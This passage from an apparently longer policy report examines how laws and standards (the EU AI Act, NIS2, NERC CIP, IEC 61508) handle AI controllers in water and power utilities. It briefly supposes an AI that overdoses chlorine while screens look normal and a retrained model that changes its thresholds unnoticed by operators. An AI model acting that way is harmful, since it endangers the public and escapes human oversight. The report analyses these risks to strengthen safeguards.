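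The plant then needs a safe state to return to. CISA recommends keeping a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the plant from a backup. For the pumps, this could be a simple rule that starts them at 3.5 metres and stops them at 4.5. Somebody has to update the rule, because last year's levels may be too low if the town has grown. Karl's utility had no written operating levels, so he would still have had to work out which levels to use after switching to manual control.

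### How long can a utility run by hand?

Recent cyberattacks show that some utilities can work without their automatic controls. Staff at Aliquippa and Plymouth ran their sites by hand, and Ukrainian crews restored power by closing breakers at the substations. The crews probably had to keep operating some equipment on site because the attackers had also damaged the remote controls.

It is less clear how long a utility can keep operating manually. CISA mentioned long periods of manual operation after the July attacks, but the accounts of Aliquippa and Plymouth give no duration. Braham restored its plant in 90 minutes, so its experience is a poor guide to a failure that lasts weeks. The evidence supports manual operation for hours and probably for days at simple sites.

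Staffing may be the main limit, because remote access has already let utilities manage with smaller crews. Assuming that each of the 16 sites Plymouth ran by hand took 20 minutes to reach and check, one person would need more than five hours to visit them all. Visiting every site every two hours would take three people per shift, or nine a day. A utility that cuts staff because AI has made them unnecessary may still have manual switches but too few people to use them.

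Not every company can or will continue without its screens, as the US gas pipeline shutdown of 2020 showed.

These cases are better evidence of whether operators can act than of whether they can notice a failure. Staff knew at once from the dead screens and changed passwords that something was wrong. An AI that slowly adds too much of a chemical to the water might leave every screen looking normal. The equipment in these attacks also ran fixed programs, so the staff hadn't spent years letting an AI make the decisions.

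### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner predicted in February 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The press release gives no method, data or probability, and refers Gartner's clients to a longer report. It also doesn't define "shut down", so people could disagree about whether an hour-long regional blackout would count as one.

As Gartner describes, a badly configured model could mistake ordinary demand for instability and disconnect customers across a region. But this could happen only if the utility let the model act without approval, and the documented uses of learned models in power are mostly forecasting and advice. Gartner's claim that modern grids "rely on AI" for real-time balancing doesn't distinguish forecasting from direct control. A misplaced decimal point in ordinary software can also cause an outage, so investigators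 might struggle to tell whether AI was to blame.

The forecast is best read as the opinion of one consultancy that sells advice on such risks, and it is a poor basis for estimating how likely a shutdown is. Gartner's practical advice, including testing changes on a simulated copy of the system and being able to undo them, is sound whether or not the prediction comes true.

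## What do laws, standards and regulators require?

Neither EU law nor US federal law currently requires a water or power company to give an AI controller fixed limits or a working override. Larger companies must meet cybersecurity requirements, which cover the computers that AI runs on. The EU's binding rules for AI in infrastructure start in December 2027, and most other documents on the subject are voluntary.

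### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice comes from CISA and eight other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Its four principles are that owners should understand AI and its risks, check whether a particular plant has a good reason to use it, assign responsibility for it and test it, and keep people overseeing it, with a safe fallback if it fails.

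A company can legally ignore this advice, because "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". But after an accident, a court deciding whether a utility had been negligent might consider what official advice recommended at the time.

The agencies also describe problems that their document can't solve. International AI standards mostly concern office IT, AI may not meet the strict safety standards that control systems need, and auditors may want an explanation of a decision that nobody can trace through the model. The agencies refer owners to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but all three are about securing AI models and their data, not about controlling a plant safely.

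### Which AI does the EU count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024) includes AI intended as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A separate entry covers AI that classifies emergency calls or decides which ambulances, fire engines or police to send first. The Copenhagen software that flagged possible cardiac arrests would probably count as high-risk under that entry.

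For infrastructure, most of the argument is about what a "safety component" is. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to operators |
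| Gas | No example given | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Road traffic | AI that adjusts traffic lights | Traffic analysis that doesn't trigger changes |

For electricity, the difference between the two columns is small. Another excluded example, AI that looks for anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, is close to the anomaly detection that counts as high-risk. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances. It accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability, but says the link between the forecast and the harm isn't direct enough.

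None of the examples covers an AI that sets chlorine doses. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory note in the AI Act, describes safety components as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the system to function. An extra pressure alarm fits that description, but a dosing controller arguably doesn't, because the plant can't work without one. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also exclude AI that only optimises performance or cost, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

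Legislators then changed the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, confirms that AI used solely for optimisation unrelated to safety is not a safety component. But any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever the vendor sells it for. A chlorine controller could fall under the second rule. The European Commission gives a similar example from farming, where crop-spraying software meant to save chemicals could endanger people near the field.

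A vendor might reply that its controller's failure wouldn't endanger anyone, because a separate probe and relay would cut off the pump. Whether that is true depends on each plant's safeguards, which the vendor may not know. Most likely, a chlorine controller counts as high-risk unless something independent would stop an overdose, while an AI that only saves electricity in aeration usually doesn't. This is still a guess, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

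The high-risk duties do not apply to components meant solely for cybersecurity, such as software that watches a grid's network traffic for intruders. They might apply to an intrusion detector that monitors tank levels and flows, if operators also rely on it to catch dangerous faults.

The draft guidelines add one more condition for infrastructure. As McCann FitzGerald explain, the company using the AI must be a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU law on resilience. The same controller could then be high-risk at a city's waterworks and unregulated at a nearby town's. A company doesn't have to tell its vendor that it has been designated, and can instead ask for a product that meets the high-risk requirements.

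### What the AI Act will require, and when

The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make it keep logs. The vendor must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. For infrastructure AI, the vendor assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

The utility must also follow the vendor's instructions and, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who needs a manager's permission to switch off the AI would probably lack that authority. If the utility controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative, so a dirty chlorine probe could cause a legal problem as well as a technical one. Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide,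 puts the maximum fine for most breaches by users at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and emergency calls, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Even then, many systems will be exempt. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a controller in November 2027, it can keep selling that controller for years without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation's explanatory notes don't specify whether retraining a model counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a dosing model could be retrained to behave quite differently and remain exempt. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even for older systems. Many European waterworks belong to towns, so how many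 must meet that deadline will depend largely on whether a town-owned company counts as a public authority.

### Cybersecurity duties that already apply in Europe

The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, drinking water and waste water. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, though many were late. Companies must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and plan how to keep operating during an attack. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. Senior managers have to approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures.

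Under NIS2, a cloud service that sends setpoints to a PLC is a supplier risk like any other, and there are no special rules for AI controllers. A utility would have to consider what happens if someone takes over that service, but not whether the model doses correctly in a storm, because a bad dose without an intruder isn't a cybersecurity incident. The electricity sector also has a binding code for the cybersecurity of cross-border power flows, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024).

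Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to manufacturers of connected products, which would include most new PLCs. From December 2027, manufacturers must ship these products with secure default settings and normally fix security flaws for at least five years. That would help with unsupported equipment, although many PLCs stay in service far longer than five years. Under the July regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements can count as meeting those of the AI Act.

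Britain's NIS Regulations of 2018 cover electricity companies and water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend them. As introduced, the Bill adds IT service companies and lets regulators designate critical suppliers, which could include a vendor that many utilities share. It also covers companies that remotely control large amounts of customers' electrical load. Like NIS2, it deals with the security of systems and mostly does not cover an AI that fails without being attacked.

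### Strict rules for the US grid, few for water

The US regulates power and water very differently. NERC writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator, FERC, approves and enforces them. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The CIP standards apply to the owners and operators of the bulk grid, so they don't cover most local distribution lines.

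No comparable system exists for water. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, with support from two water industry associations, arguing that the agency had imposed a new requirement without following the proper procedure. An appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

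A 2018 law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated controls, and to write an emergency plan. They must renew both every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so. The law doesn't set a minimum standard of protection, so a utility can identify an exposed modem as a risk and leave it connected.

Another federal law, passed in 2022, will require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The detailed rules were still forthcoming in August 2026, according to a survey of the law for power generators (Mondaq, 2026). The rules would apply whether or not AI was involved in an incident.

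### When a model changes but the records don't

The NERC standard CIP-010 requires grid companies to control changes to their computers. A company records a baseline for each system, which has traditionally listed its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise and document any change to this baseline. This works well for ordinary software, because its behaviour normally changes only with a new version.

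An AI service can change its behaviour without changing anything on that list. Suppose a vendor's cloud model advises operators when to reduce the load on a power line, and the control room has only a small program that displays the advice. At first, the model recommends action when the line is forecast to reach 95 percent of its rating. The vendor then retrains the model, and the threshold rises to 99 percent. The display program still has the same version number, ports and patches, so a comparison with the baseline shows no difference.

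Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* raises this problem and two similar ones. A vendor may switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new source of data. Ampyx sells advice to utilities, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap follows from how the baseline works. The problem doesn't affect every system, because if the utility installs the model on its own computers, a new model file should appear in its records like any other software.

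Some AI tools may fall outside the CIP standards, which mainly cover systems whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that only gives operators advice for later in the day might not meet that definition, even if they nearly always follow the advice.

A utility can close most of the gap with a contract that requires notice of every model change and gives the utility the right to delay it. To catch updates the vendor did not report, it can also run the same 200 past grid situations through the service every night and investigate if the recommendations change. Ampyx suggests that utilities also ask who or what has authorised access, including AI agents, and whether their logs are good enough to reconstruct an incident.

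### State measures and an industry framework

As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's Corporation Commission had gone furthest, opening an inquiry (docket AU-00000A-26-0060) that asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. It expected to hold a workshop in October. The inquiry's questions should produce useful information about advisory AI, but they don't directly cover AI that controls pumps or breakers.

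Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits how far the government can restrict computing, but it also covers AI control. When AI controls critical infrastructure, even partly, whoever deploys it must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The deployer may write the policy after the system is running. The deployer also chooses the limits and tests, so two plants could both comply yet have very different levels of protection.

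The power industry is trying to write its own common method for evaluating AI. In August 2026 its research institute, EPRI (2026), announced SAFERai.power, an initiative that will produce a framework for sorting uses of AI by risk and by how much the AI does without approval. It will also produce templates for the evidence that vendors and utilities should provide, and a free, open-source tool for assessing whether a system is ready.

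The founding members include NERC, PJM and many large power companies, so the method could become a common expectation even without legal force. Microsoft and Nvidia, which profit from the adoption of AI, are also members. The announcement includes no delivery date or requirement to use the results. The evidence templates could be the most useful part for a small utility, which could ask vendors to fill one in before buying from them.

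### Can a learned component pass a safety standard?

Functional-safety standards are usually voluntary, but regulators, insurers and customers often expect companies to follow them. The main one, IEC 61508, assumes that engineers can write down what a safety program must do and trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A neural network has no line of code for a requirement such as "stop the pump above 4 milligrams per litre". The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in every grade of safety system except the lowest.

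ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more detailed. It classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well engineers can check the technology. An AI that decides when to shut off a chlorine pump is part of the safety function and gets the closest scrutiny. An AI that sets the normal dose isn't part of that function, but it can still affect safety indirectly. Existing safety standards are enough for checking some simple models. Others need extra methods, and for a third group no adequate methods are known. The report contains explanations and recommendations, but no requirements that a product could be certified against. The same standards bodies have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would set such requirements.

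The easiest way to satisfy these standards is to keep AI out of the safety function. That doesn't make the AI irrelevant to safety, because a bad controller makes the safety system act more often. For a system that acts only rarely,

accidents per year = (times per year the safety system has to act) × (chance that it fails when needed)

Suppose an ordinary chlorine controller causes a dangerous overdose once every 11 years, and the safety system fails one time in 100. An accident would happen about once every 1,100 years. With the same safety system, an AI controller that causes a dangerous overdose every year would lead to an accident about once every 100 years.

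IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, doesn't let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they build it to the requirements for safety systems. An engineer who replaces that controller with AI needs evidence that the AI is at least as reliable. A three-month trial without a dangerous failure is far too short to provide that evidence.

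### Who is liable when an AI breaks a reliability rule?

If a grid company follows an AI's advice and overloads a line in breach of a NERC standard, the penalty would fall on the company, not its software vendor, because NERC's rules bind the grid's users, owners and operators. Blaming the AI wouldn't remove the violation. Mondaq notes that both intentional and unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties. The amount depends partly on the company's record, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme, so test results and logs of the AI's advice could reduce a penalty.

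The company could then try to recover the money from the vendor, but its contract may prevent this or cap the amount. In an invented example, if the cap is a year's fees of $200,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the company bears at least $800,000 itself. Insurance might not cover that loss, since standard policies may exclude losses caused by AI or cyber incidents.

People harmed by the failure might also sue the utility for inadequate testing or oversight, or the vendor for a defective product. It is uncertain how courts will divide the blame, because it can be hard to show why a model made a particular decision. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against vendors easier by treating software as a product, so someone made ill by a defect in a dosing program won't have to prove that the vendor was careless. The directive compensates individuals, so a utility can't use it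 to recover a fine. According to Agent Liability EU, a utility that substantially modifies the software may itself be liable.

If several generating companies use similar AI models to bid in an electricity market, their prices could move together without any agreement between them. Mondaq warns that this might lead to accusations of collusion or market manipulation.

### Would more binding rules help?

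Voluntary guidance can change faster than law. CISA and its partners could revise their guidance in weeks. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for infrastructure will start 40 months later, by which time the AI on sale will be very different. However, the utilities most likely to follow voluntary advice are probably those that already have security staff.

A binding rule doesn't guarantee compliance. The 2018 water law was binding, but most of the systems in the EPA's 2024 inspection figures were still violating basic requirements. Enforcing rules takes inspectors, and small utilities need money and help to comply.

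The existing rules mostly deal with that problem by leaving small utilities out.

| Rule | Who has to comply | A waterworks serving 1,700 people |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly companies with at least 50 staff, or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets | Probably exempt |
| AI Act, for infrastructure | Vendors and users of safety components at designated critical entities | Probably exempt |
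| UK NIS Regulations | Water suppliers serving at least 200,000 people | Exempt |
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the bulk grid | Exempt |
| US water law of 2018 | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | Exempt |

Braham, one of the Minnesota cities attacked in July 2026, is about that size. Exempting such a place from a long compliance process is reasonable, since it probably has no one to do the paperwork, but it also leaves the places with the weakest defences with the fewest duties.

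Legislators could instead put more of the burden on vendors, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. A vendor can test its controller once and spread the cost over hundreds of customers, while a town would have to pay for the same test alone. But only the utility can disconnect an old modem or practise running its pumps by hand. For those tasks, a short binding rule would probably work better than a long one. It could ban factory passwords and unprotected connections from the internet to a controller, and require a tested way to run without AI. An inspector could check all of that in an afternoon. Detailed advice on training data or model updates changes too quickly for such a rule and fits better in guidance.
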